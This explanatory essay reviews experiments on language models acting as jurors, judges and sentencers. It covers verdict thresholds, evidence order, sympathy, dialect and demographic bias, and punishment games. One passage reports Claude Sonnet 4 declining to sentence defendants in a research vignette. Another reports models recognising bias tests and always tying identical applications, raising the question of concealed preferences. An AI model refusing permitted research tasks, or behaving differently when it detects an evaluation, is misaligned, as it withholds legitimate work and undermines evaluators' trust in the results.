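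The models put the probability of guilt at 63.56 on average, compared with 58.82 for the people in the earlier experiment. Yet they returned a guilty verdict in only 21% of responses, while people did so in 49%. The models answered nine other questions before giving a verdict, such as how credible the accuser seemed, which might have influenced them. But a pilot study without those questions, using only GPT-4o and Claude, had similar results, with an average probability of 63.30 and guilty verdicts in 26% of responses.

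The number of accusers had by far the largest effect on the models' verdicts. Having five instead of one multiplied the odds of a conviction by about 18. Given the overall conviction rate of 21%, this implies that the models convicted in roughly 3% or 4% of cases with one accuser and just under 40% of those with five. People were also more likely to convict when there were multiple accusers. The delay in reporting barely influenced people, but the models convicted more often after 5 years than after 35, apparently because they rated the accuser's memory as stronger.

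### How a higher estimate can bring fewer convictions

A juror who thinks a defendant is probably guilty may still acquit, because criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. We can describe this as a threshold, where the juror convicts only if they estimate the probability of guilt to be at least, say, 90%. The conviction rate then depends on how many estimates reach the threshold, which is hard to infer from the average estimate. The two invented juries below illustrate this.

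| Jury | Estimates of guilt | Mean | Convictions at a threshold of 90 | Convictions at a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 | 64 | 0 | 5 |
| Five people | 10, 20, 70, 95, 95 | 58 | 2 | 3 |

The models have a higher mean than the people, but none of them comes near the threshold of 90, so none convicts. The people disagree widely, and two of them are sure enough to convict. If the threshold is lowered to 50, every model convicts, but only three of the people do.

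The real estimates also differed in spread. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, was between 22 and 32 points for people, depending on the version of the trial. It was 11.8 for o1, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 2.7 for Claude. Claude's average of 62 was higher than the human average, but its answers were so close together that hardly any can have reached a high threshold. Sun and colleagues' regression results suggest that Claude's odds of convicting were about a fiftieth of o1's. GPT-4o had the lowest average probability of the three models but seems to have convicted most often.

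Sun and colleagues conclude that the models required stronger proof than people did. This is plausible, but the averages and conviction rates alone don't establish it, since the two invented juries behave differently with the same threshold. People convicted about half the time, so if their estimates were spread evenly around the average of 59, their threshold was also about 59. With that threshold, the models would have convicted in most of their responses. Alternatively, people may have been divided into two camps, as in the table, with many nearly certain of guilt. A plot of each person's estimate against their verdict would show which explanation is right.

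Some of the models' explanations support the first one. According to these, a not guilty verdict means only that the evidence does not meet the criminal standard, not that the defendant is innocent. However, a model's explanation is not always a reliable guide to what produced its answer.

The models were a little more suspicious of the defendant than people were, but much less willing to convict him. A model that gives the verdict is therefore more lenient than these mock jurors. If the model only supplies a probability and an official makes the decision, the official's threshold matters more than the model's. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is a threshold of just over 50%. At that threshold, nearly all of Claude's estimates would count against the defendant. If the other estimates followed a bell curve, so would about nine in ten of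 those from GPT-4o and o1 but only about six in ten of people's, which would make the models harsher than people.

### Different models lean in different directions

Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked a narrower question, about how incriminating a single piece of evidence is. Roughly 1,200 American adults read about a robbery trial in which an accomplice's confession implicated the defendant, more or less directly depending on the version. They rated how much more likely the confession made them to find him guilty, from 0 to 10. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 to answer as each of these people would, given the person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. (In an earlier attempt they had let the models invent the jurors, and one model came up with Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*.)

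| Model | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.04 | 2.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.34 | 3.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.81 | 2.93 |

Claude rated the confession as much less incriminating than people did, and Gemini rated it as somewhat more so. GPT-4.1's average rating was almost the same as the human average, but its individual ratings were typically off by two and a half points. People's ratings were on average 2.03 points from the human mean, so a program that ignored the personal details and always gave that mean would have been more accurate than any of the three models.

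These results make it hard to say that models generally tend to believe or doubt the prosecution. Judged only by absolute error, which ignores direction, Claude and Gemini would have seemed to have similar faults.

### The order of the evidence

How a case is presented can also determine whether a model seems harsh. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which came last. In roughly half of the trials, they also asked for a guilt rating after the first part. The models gave their final ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The researchers ran 720 trials per model to match an earlier experiment in which about 120 Polish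 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people gave 715 ratings.

The average final ratings were as follows.

| Who rated | Exonerating part last, no early rating | Exonerating part last, early rating | Incriminating part last, no early rating | Incriminating part last, early rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

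People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating part of the same evidence came last. When they gave no early rating, changing the order moved people's average rating by 0.84 points, GPT-4o's by 1.23 and the newer GPT-5.2's by only 0.23.

The early rating affected people and the two models differently. In people, it strengthened the influence of whichever part came last, so it helped the defendant when the exonerating part came second and hurt him when the incriminating part did. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both cases, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. GPT-5.2's rose only when the incriminating part came last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may be anchoring on its own earlier answer, or that any extra question might have the same effect. Asking about something other than guilt halfway through would help to separate these explanations.

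The ratings are close when averaged over the four columns, at about 4.9 for people, 4.6 for GPT-4o and 5.0 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-4o was a full point more lenient than people under the first procedure and slightly harsher under the last, so either procedure alone would reveal little about the model's general tendency.

The researchers also tried to remove these effects by changing the instructions. One prompt told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to take its time and reason carefully, and a third to be ready to justify its rating from details of the case. For GPT-4o, the careful reasoning prompt reduced the effect of order by 0.32 points, and no prompt reliably changed the effect of the early rating. For GPT-5.2, the justification prompt increased the effect of order by 0.39 points, and both it and the legal expert prompt increased the effect of the early rating.

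None of the prompts removed the effect of order from either model. But the experiment tested only a few prompts and had the models answer with a number alone, so it does not show what would happen if a model wrote out its reasoning first. A more direct remedy would be to run each case in both orders and average the ratings. This would stop the order from favouring one side, though it would not make a biased rating correct.

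### The war crimes appeal

Jurors mostly decide what happened, while appeal judges decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly, so an appeal tests more clearly whether someone follows rules. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The appeal came from a military commander convicted of helping an allied army commit the crimes. The legal question was whether helping is enough for guilt, or whether the help must be "specifically directed" towards the crimes.

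Some judges received a precedent, an earlier decision on the same legal point, that favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was described either as deeply regretting the violence and having worked for reconciliation after the war, or as showing no remorse and publicly ridiculing the tribunal. His attitude after the war has no bearing on whether his earlier actions were a crime.

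GPT-4o judged each of the four versions 25 times. The percentages below show how often each group upheld the conviction and are calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unrepentant | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Remorseful | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
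| Unrepentant | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The defendant's character influenced only the judges. GPT-4o upheld the conviction less often when the precedent favoured reversal, but precedent had no significant effect on the judges. They actually upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal, which is hard to explain by either legal reasoning or sympathy for the defendant. Some of this may be chance, since there were fewer than eight judges per row on average.

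The students' decisions resembled GPT-4o's more than the judges' did. Legal scholars call this style formalist, after formalism, the view that judges should consider only legal rules. The rival view, legal realism, holds that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and many realists think they should.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction every time precedent supported it, and added some remarks on why the law was good. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it said in every version that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction.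 The portrayal of the defendant made a difference only when they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, and by their account the remorseful defendant then did worse.

GPT-4o could not take in all the documents, so it read summaries of the precedent and of the trial judgment, which ran to about 164,000 words. Some later models could read everything. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight runs with full documents, though in one of those four it worked against the remorseful defendant. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and was unaffected by sympathy at both temperature settings. Many of the models tested were therefore unaffected by sympathy, but not all.

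### A car accident with a right answer

A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary one in *Silicon Formalism*. A woman is seriously injured in a car crash and sues the friend who was driving. Her damages for pain and suffering amount to $750,000. Under Nebraska law, she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 when the judges took part. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

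In half of the versions, the court is in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the state where the accident happened. In the others, it is in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took this to mean the state where the driver and the injured woman both lived at the time, which was never the state of the accident. They also varied which state was the site of the accident and which was the home state, and whether the driver or the woman was more sympathetic.

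The 61 federal judges in the original experiment chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, and GPT-4o was right in 90% of cases. GPT-4.1 was right in 50%, because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived, which was correct in the South Dakota cases but not in the Wyoming ones.

This time sympathy did not influence the judges either, which is a reason for caution about the war crimes result, since it came from half as many judges. The judges here seem to have disliked the cap. The law called for it in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. In the two South Dakota versions where the standard pointed to the cap, 18% and 33% of the judges applied it. The file described the woman's injuries in gruesome detail, and Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny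 her full compensation, whether or not they liked her.

The 52% figure may also understate how often the judges followed the law. South Dakota's standard lists several considerations, including where the injury happened and where the relationship between the two people was centred. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard always requires the law of the shared home state. If they are right, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion, and the gap between judges and GPT-5 is smaller than it looks. The Wyoming rule leaves judges less discretion, and they followed the law more often under it.

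### Whether ignoring sympathy is harsh

In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o was harsher overall than the judges, upholding 87% of convictions compared with about 74%. But it was harsher only toward the remorseful defendant, whose conviction it upheld in 90% of its decisions, compared with 56% for the judges. It upheld the unrepentant defendant's conviction in 84% of its decisions, compared with 93% for the judges. Because GPT-4o ignored sympathy, it showed neither the judges' mercy toward a likeable defendant nor their extra severity toward an unlikeable one.

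Whether a model that ignores sympathy is harsher on average than judges therefore depends on the defendants. Replacing judges with such a model will produce more convictions if judges mostly see defendants they feel sorry for, but may produce fewer if most defendants seem arrogant or unrepentant. An experiment with equal numbers of each doesn't show which is more common in real courts.

The car accident case shows that following the law strictly can also favour the defendant. Compensation is not a punishment, but the driver would have had to pay roughly half of the full $750,000 himself. GPT-5 applied the cap in half of its decisions, as the law required. The judges avoided it when they could, which was kinder to the injured woman but harder on the driver.

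Some models judge defendants more harshly after a plea for sympathy. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, gave 20 models 500 invented American criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant expressing remorse, asking for sympathy or trying to justify the act. Each verdict had a score from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime). The statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average, it raised the score for 15 of the 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 (by 0.39 points) and GPT-5.5 (by 0.11), and lowered it for the other five, most for Gemini 3 Flash (by 0.55).

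These are small effects on a 15-point scale, and Wu had no human jurors judge the same cases. A statement can also contain evidence. In one case, a woman accused of stabbing her partner says that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted in panic. She is asking for sympathy and claiming self-defence, but she also admits that she stabbed him. A juror could reasonably judge her more severely after reading this without being hostile to remorse.

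### Rules or discretion

Perhaps the best argument for rules is that sympathy is a poor guide to what people deserve. It goes to those who are attractive, articulate or good at showing remorse. If two commanders gave the same help to the same army, it is hard to justify convicting only the one who insulted the court. Sympathy's influence is also hidden. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a higher court reading those reasons could not have found or corrected the problem.

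Rules can also be more lenient than the people who apply them, so judges who depart from a rule are not always doing so out of mercy. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York, where judges were legally required to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. Many also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a statistical model could have reduced the number of people in jail by 41.9% without any increase in crime. That model was a specialised program for predicting risk, so the result is little evidence of how a chatbot would decide.

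The argument for discretion is that the people who write rules cannot foresee every case, and a judge who can depart from a rule can prevent an absurd or cruel result. Posner and Saran argue that this helps maintain public confidence in the courts. One example is the damages cap, which Kansas's supreme court struck down in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, because it violated the right to a jury trial. Courts in other states have struck down similar caps. The judges who avoided the cap broke the rule as it then stood, but their decisions were closer to the later law than the decisions that earned GPT-5 a perfect score.

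Judges also differ, so some will resist a bad rule, and their disagreement gives higher courts and legislators a reason to reconsider it. A single model used in every court would apply the rule to everyone in the same way, and there might be no dissenting decisions to draw attention to it.

Posner and Saran lean towards discretion, partly because GPT-4o decided like the students. They argue that GPT-4o must be worse than professional judges unless students are better than professionals too. This argument is too hasty, because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's personality and still be worse at most of the job. The judges in this experiment are also an odd model of good discretion, since they upheld convictions more often when the precedent favoured reversal.

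Whether a model should consider remorse also depends on the stage of the case. Remorse after a crime cannot change whether the person committed it, so under the law it should not affect the verdict. But it can often justify a shorter sentence, as a confession and repayment did in the Hunan fraud case. A model that ignored remorse in sentencing would be too harsh by legal standards. These experiments tested judgments of guilt and liability, so although sympathy for the defendant did not sway GPT-4o, that is not evidence that it would refuse to shorten his sentence.

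## The same crime with a different defendant, victim or prompt

Factors other than sympathy can also influence a judgment when legally they shouldn't. Researchers look for them with vignettes that are identical except for one detail, such as the defendant's sex. Hu and colleagues used this method on real Chinese judgments, and others have used it on invented cases. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers answer job advertisements with identical applications under different names.

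The comparison works only if everything else stays the same. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), models rated job applications from 1 to 5. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, rewording the instructions lowered the ratings of applicants with Black names by about a hundredth of a point. In one part of the experiment, the drop had seemed to be about a third of a point, but the Black names in that part happened to be on weaker applications.

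The detail must also be one that the law really excludes, and several of these studies are less clear about that than they seem.

### Sexual orientation

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The abstract doesn't give the size of the gap, so it isn't clear from the abstract how much the gap matters.

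The gap was concentrated in scenarios where the context drew attention to sexual orientation. Orientation alone doesn't justify a longer sentence, but it can sometimes change the apparent motive. If a heterosexual man attacks a stranger outside a gay bar, for example, a judge may suspect that he hates gay people, a motive that many legal systems treat as a reason for a heavier sentence. That motive is less likely if the attacker is gay. Some of the gap would be defensible if the scenarios included cases like this.

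Adding general legal principles to the prompt narrowed but did not close the gap. None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation, just as none of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

Older models had a similar tendency in a different task. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024) found that five models' long written answers tended to favour sexual minorities over heterosexual people, and Black, Asian and Latin American people over White people. In three comparisons, Mistral's model disfavoured heterosexual people every time, even when the question was meant to favour them.

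Real courts may do the opposite. Rolfe (2025), in *Bias in Sentencing Men for Sexual Offenses Against Minors*, studied 380 men in American prisons for such offences. When the victim was aged 14 to 17, the median minimum sentence was 30 years if the victim was male and 15 if female. Rolfe sees this as evidence of prejudice about sexual orientation. It is weak evidence about how courts treat gay defendants in general, because the comparison is by the victim's sex rather than the offender's orientation, the men were a convenience sample, and the crimes may have differed in other ways.

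### Shop theft in Poland

Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, gave models indictments in Polish for stealing a smartphone from a shop. Guards stopped the defendant about 50 metres from the door and recovered the phone undamaged. The defendant admitted the theft and said they could not afford a phone. These are the average prison terms.

| Detail changed | Model | Average term (months) | Statistically significant? |
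|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Mixtral 8x7B | Men 8.9, women 6.6 | No |
| Sex | Llama 3.3 70B | Men 6.0, women 5.9 | No |
| Sex | Gemma 2 9B | Men 5.0, women 4.5 | No |
| Birthplace, men | Gemma 2 9B | Warsaw 5.0, Middle East or Africa 3.7 | No |
| Birthplace, women | Gemma 2 9B | Warsaw 4.5, Middle East or Africa 2.4 | Yes |
| Education | Mixtral 8x7B | Technical school 8.0, economics degree 7.4, vocational school 6.5, law degree 5.3 | Law degree against technical school or economics degree |

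Mixtral's gap of 2.3 months between men and women could easily have arisen by chance. Its sentences for men alone ranged from 0 to 40 months, even though their files differed only in the name.

The researchers used birthplace as a stand-in for ethnicity, and Gemma was milder to defendants born abroad. Llama 3.3 gave all groups sentences of about six months, but the average period of suspension was 16.6 months for men born abroad and 23.4 for men born in Warsaw. An offender with a suspended sentence stays out of prison unless they break its conditions, so the shorter average could mean that Llama was more lenient to the foreign-born men. It could also mean that Llama sent more of them straight to prison, if answers without a suspension counted as zero, as they did in the team's other study. Mixtral's birthplace figures are almost identical to Llama's, which suggests a copying error, so I would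 ignore them.

The education experiment also changed the defendant's job and wages. Defendants with law degrees received the shortest terms, even though a judge might reasonably doubt that a well-paid lawyer could not afford a phone.

A companion study by the same team, *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (2025), varied the defendant's sex, the number of children (none to five) and the value of the stolen item (1,000 to 10,000 zloty). It tested Mixtral and the older Llama 2. Neither model's sentences differed significantly by sex. Llama 2's average sentence rose from 5.3 months for defendants with no children to 5.9 for those with five. But the paper reports exactly the same averages, correlation and significance level for the effect of the item's value on Llama 2's sentences, so at least one of the two sets of results is probably a mistake. Neither the number of children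 nor the item's value had a clear effect on Mixtral's sentences. The abstract highlights the treatment of mothers, but the results by number of children don't separate mothers from fathers.

The paper describes all three details as irrelevant under Polish law, but its conclusion calls the value of the item legally relevant. The conclusion is closer to the law, because Article 53 of the Polish Criminal Code requires courts to consider the extent of the harm and the offender's personal circumstances. A thief who takes ten times as much can expect a somewhat heavier sentence, so Mixtral's insensitivity to value may be a fault. A court can also consider whether the offender has children, since sending a parent to prison harms them. Sex and birthplace are much clearer examples of details that should make no difference.

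The statute allows three months to five years in prison, so all the averages are near or below the bottom of the range. Gemma's average of 2.4 months for foreign-born women is below the legal minimum, so some of its answers must have given no prison time or an unlawfully short term. Sentences this low in the range aren't necessarily lenient, because Polish courts can replace a short prison term for theft with a fine or restricted liberty, and they may often do so for a first offence when the shop gets its phone back. Neither study compared the models' sentences with court records.

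The choice of model probably affected the sentence more than any personal detail about the defendant. In the companion study by Struniawski and colleagues, Llama 2 and Mixtral both typically gave six months, but Llama 2 usually suspended the term for two years, while Mixtral usually did not.

### Doctors, famous companies and victims

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 for two biases that researchers have found in people. The "virtuous victim" effect leads people to see others as more moral because someone has wronged them. In the halo effect, one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influences unrelated judgments, though people sometimes punish high-status defendants more heavily.

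Each model answered each version ten times. The human figures come from earlier research.

| Change to the case | Effect in models | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad instead of returning it (student's moral character, 9-point scale) | +0.5 to +1.9 | +0.5 |
| A prestigious company, not an ordinary one, discriminates against staff (compensation) | 1.6 to 3.1 times as much | 3 times as much |
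| A doctor, not a receptionist, steals from patients (sentence) | −3 to +13 months | +8 months |
| An expert on the defendant's mental state comes from Ohio State, not Yale (likelihood of a death sentence, 10-point scale) | +0.1 to +0.6 | +1.5 |

Compared with people, the models mostly showed a stronger virtuous victim effect and a weaker halo effect. Only DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor a much longer sentence, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to sentence either defendant.

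Some of these differences may be legitimate. A doctor who steals from patients abuses a position of trust, which can justify a heavier sentence. When a prestigious company discriminates against its employees, they may also lose higher salaries.

Ten answers per company are also too few when they vary as much as those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which awarded anything from $20 million to $325 million. Its average was $74.5 million against the prestigious company and $24.3 million against the ordinary one, a ratio of about 3, which made it look as biased as people. The $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary one add up to only $243 million. Without that award, the prestigious company's average falls to about $47 million and the ratio to 1.9.

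In the virtuous victim test, Liu asked only about the victim's character, not about punishment, though someone who thinks highly of a victim may also want a heavier sentence for the offender. A second test was about sexual assault. Earlier research had found that people thought less highly of a victim who had at first consented to sexual contact, but Liu did not find this in the models. However, only the two versions of ChatGPT gave usable answers to both assault scenarios, and they gave the victim the maximum score of 9 in each. One of them also gave her a 9 in the version with no assault, so its rating could not have gone up.

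### Speakers of African American English

The best-known study of this type, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The prompts used tweets in African American English, which has its own consistent grammar, and tweets in standard American English, but never mentioned race. Some pairs of tweets had the same meaning, with "I be so happy" in one and "I am so happy" in the other.

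In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime. In another, they had to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death. The only evidence in both was a tweet by the defendant that had nothing to do with any crime. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two outcomes, adjusted them for the model's preference without a tweet, and counted the more probable one as the decision.

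| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These rates are a poor measure of how severe the models were overall, because a tweet about a bad dream cannot justify a conviction and the adjustment makes each decision relative to the model's own starting point. The important finding is the difference between the dialects, which might be smaller in a real trial, where there would be evidence.

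Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated Black people with only positive traits when a prompt mentioned race, but associated speakers of the dialect with negative traits. Training on human feedback had apparently improved the models' statements about race without removing the hidden prejudice.

Newer models still have this prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. On average, the models called a text professional 77 percentage points less often when it was in African American English than when the same text was in standard English. They judged the writer hireable 31 points less often and the text angry 15 points more often. The differences were in the same direction for all 19 models on each question.

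The prejudice extends beyond American dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested how ten models judge possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. The models judged Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, more favourably than standard American English for tenants, but less favourably for the more personal roles of neighbour and roommate.

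None of these newer experiments tested verdicts or sentencing. Their results make it plausible that current models would still convict speakers of African American English more often, but a model that rates a speaker as angry might acquit them for lack of evidence. Repeating the 2024 experiment on current models with realistic case files would test this directly.

### Why some groups do better and others worse

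The idea that models copy society's prejudices explains only some of the results. It fits the dialect results well, but not the longer sentences for heterosexual defendants or Gemma's shorter terms for women born in the Middle East and Africa. Models also differ from one another. In the Chinese cases, most of the models that treated the sexes differently were milder to women, but three were harsher. In the mock trial for sexual assault, *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that the models were biased against White defendants, but so were the human jurors.

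Törnberg offers a partial explanation. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, while real employers tend to do the opposite. Discrimination by name is easy to test for, so developers may have trained models to avoid it and overcorrected, without addressing prejudice about dialect, which is less visible. The same process could explain why defendants did better when the case described them as LGBTQ.

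But naming a group does not always protect it. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that three models became more biased against African American English when the prompt named the dialect. In Törnberg's experiment, 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as slightly more aggressive. The correction may apply only to particular questions, such as whom to hire, rather than to a group in general. If so, a model's fairness in hiring is little evidence that it would sentence people fairly.

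The prompt can also change which defendants a model favours. Wu told models to act as jurors with particular backgrounds and political views. These simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants with opposing backgrounds and more lenient on those who resembled them.

Some recent models show little bias based on names. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The Polish studies also made many comparisons but report no such correction, so a few of their significant results may be due to chance.

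Models can also recognise this sort of test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, they always ranked them as tied. The models were then asked what the request was for, and about 89% of the time they described it as a test of fairness or bias. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. But a test that always ends in a tie cannot show how a model would treat applicants whose files differ in substance. This is less of a problem in sentencing experiments that show one case per conversation, because the model never sees the other version.

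Even a perfect comparison between two defendants cannot show which of them received the right sentence. Suppose a model gives a heterosexual man 30 months and a gay man 24 months for the same assault. The model is too harsh on the heterosexual man if courts usually give 24 months, and too lenient on the gay man if they usually give 30. If courts usually give 12, both sentences are at least twice the norm, and that excess matters more than the six-month difference. A developer could remove the disparity by making the model give both men either 24 or 30 months, but would need a benchmark to choose between the two sentences.

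## Paying to punish unfairness in an economic game

A model gives up nothing by recommending a prison term, and neither does a judge by imposing one. Economists and psychologists also study punishment through games in which players must pay to punish. Choosing to punish in these games shows a player's willingness to give something up, as well as their opinion.

### How the game works

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapted a well-known game of this kind. Two players earn 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, decides on a split that the other has to accept. The split is either equal or favors the divider, ranging from 16:14 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points of their own then sees the split and the price of punishing the divider, which is between 0 and 9 points. The observer can leave the split unchanged, or pay the price and cut the divider's earnings to zero.

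For example, if the split is 18:12 and the price is 4, an observer who punishes keeps 6 points instead of 10. The divider gets nothing instead of 18, and the other player still gets 12.

Psychologists call this third-party punishment and treat it as a measure of people's willingness to enforce norms, in this case fair sharing. The unfairness did not harm the observer, who gains no points by paying to punish it. The players also change every round, so the observer can't benefit from teaching a divider to behave better. The main remaining reason to punish seems to be caring about the norm, but *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) describes a long debate over whether such punishment comes from moral commitment or strategic self-interest.

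### How often models and people punished

In the main experiment, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults played 60 rounds each, one for every combination of six splits and ten prices. The researchers then had each of four models simulate every participant, based on the person's age, sex and scores on several psychological questionnaires. This produced 4,068 simulated participants. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of these, o3-mini and R1 reason step by step before answering. With a second experiment and some checks, the study covered 1,159 people and 796,100 decisions. But the simulated participants all came from four models, the newest from May 2025, so the study is weaker evidence about models in general than readers might expect from its size.

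All four models punished more often than people. The odds of punishing were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. These ratios can make the differences in probability seem larger than they are. At an average split and price, a typical person had about a 30% chance of punishing. Applying the ratios to that figure gives 83% for o3-mini and 95% for DeepSeek-R1.

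Adding up the coefficients of the researchers' regressions gives the percentage of rounds in which each group punished.

| Who | All unequal splits | 16:14, free | 16:14, price 9 | 20:10, free | 20:10, price 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 39% | 9% | 84% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 82% | 99% | 35% | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
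| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 98% | 85% | 99% | 90% |

People weighed how unfair the split was against how much punishing cost. They usually didn't punish a 16:14 split even when punishing was free, and most didn't punish a 20:10 split when it cost 9 of their 10 points. The models' punishment rate jumped to nearly 100% as soon as the split was unequal, so it barely rose as splits became more unequal. DeepSeek-V3 punished almost every unequal split and almost no equal ones.

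The exception was o3-mini, which treated small and large unfairness alike when punishing was free, but punished 35% of 16:14 splits and 82% of 20:10 splits when the price was 9. It was much harsher than people, but its punishment depended on both unfairness and cost. Liu and colleagues also found that the two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two.

GPT-3.5 became more likely to punish as the price of punishing rose, which is hard to explain as a concern for fairness. It also punished about half of the dividers who had shared the points equally, whereas people punished about a tenth of them. Its high rate of punishment is therefore poor evidence that it was enforcing a norm.

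The instructions may have contributed to the jump at 16:14. They described an equal split as possibly fair and every other split as "not absolutely fair". A model that took this wording as a rule would punish a divider who kept one extra point as readily as one who kept five. But people had similar instructions, so the wording alone cannot explain the gap between them and the models.

### Asking about feelings

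In the main experiment, people and models rated their feelings twice per round, once after seeing the split and once after deciding. Each rating had one number for how pleasant the feeling was and one for how intense. People gave their ratings by clicking on a grid, and the models wrote the numbers.

Less pleasant feelings went with more punishment of unequal splits. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.19 for people, −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. For people and every model except GPT-3.5, reported mood also improved more after punishing than after letting the split stand.

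A correlation cannot show that feelings cause punishment, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which the models played the same 60 rounds without questions about feelings. Separately, 76 people played five rounds without the questions, ten with them and five without. Both the models and the people punished more when they had to report their feelings. The odds of punishment roughly doubled for people and o3-mini, and were multiplied by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5.

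Any extra task might have had this effect, so the researchers gave another 66 people an arithmetic task instead. They solved two sums, such as 10 + 40 and 15 + 35, and clicked on the matching point of an identical grid. The arithmetic task did not change how often they punished. People who reported feelings punished slightly more than those who did sums, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper gives no results for models on the arithmetic task, so it rules out this explanation only for people.

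### Whether the models use emotion

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to make decisions. In their account, unfairness puts a model into an emotion-like state, which makes the model more likely to punish. They argue that the second experiment rules out the simpler explanation that the models merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text.

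The result can be explained without assuming that the model has feelings. Each part of a model's answer depends on the text before it, including what the model has just written. In human writing, people who say that an injustice makes them angry often go on to demand a penalty. A model that has learned this pattern is more likely to choose punishment after writing that it has a strongly negative feeling. The question also implies that the split might be upsetting, which could make condemnation more salient.

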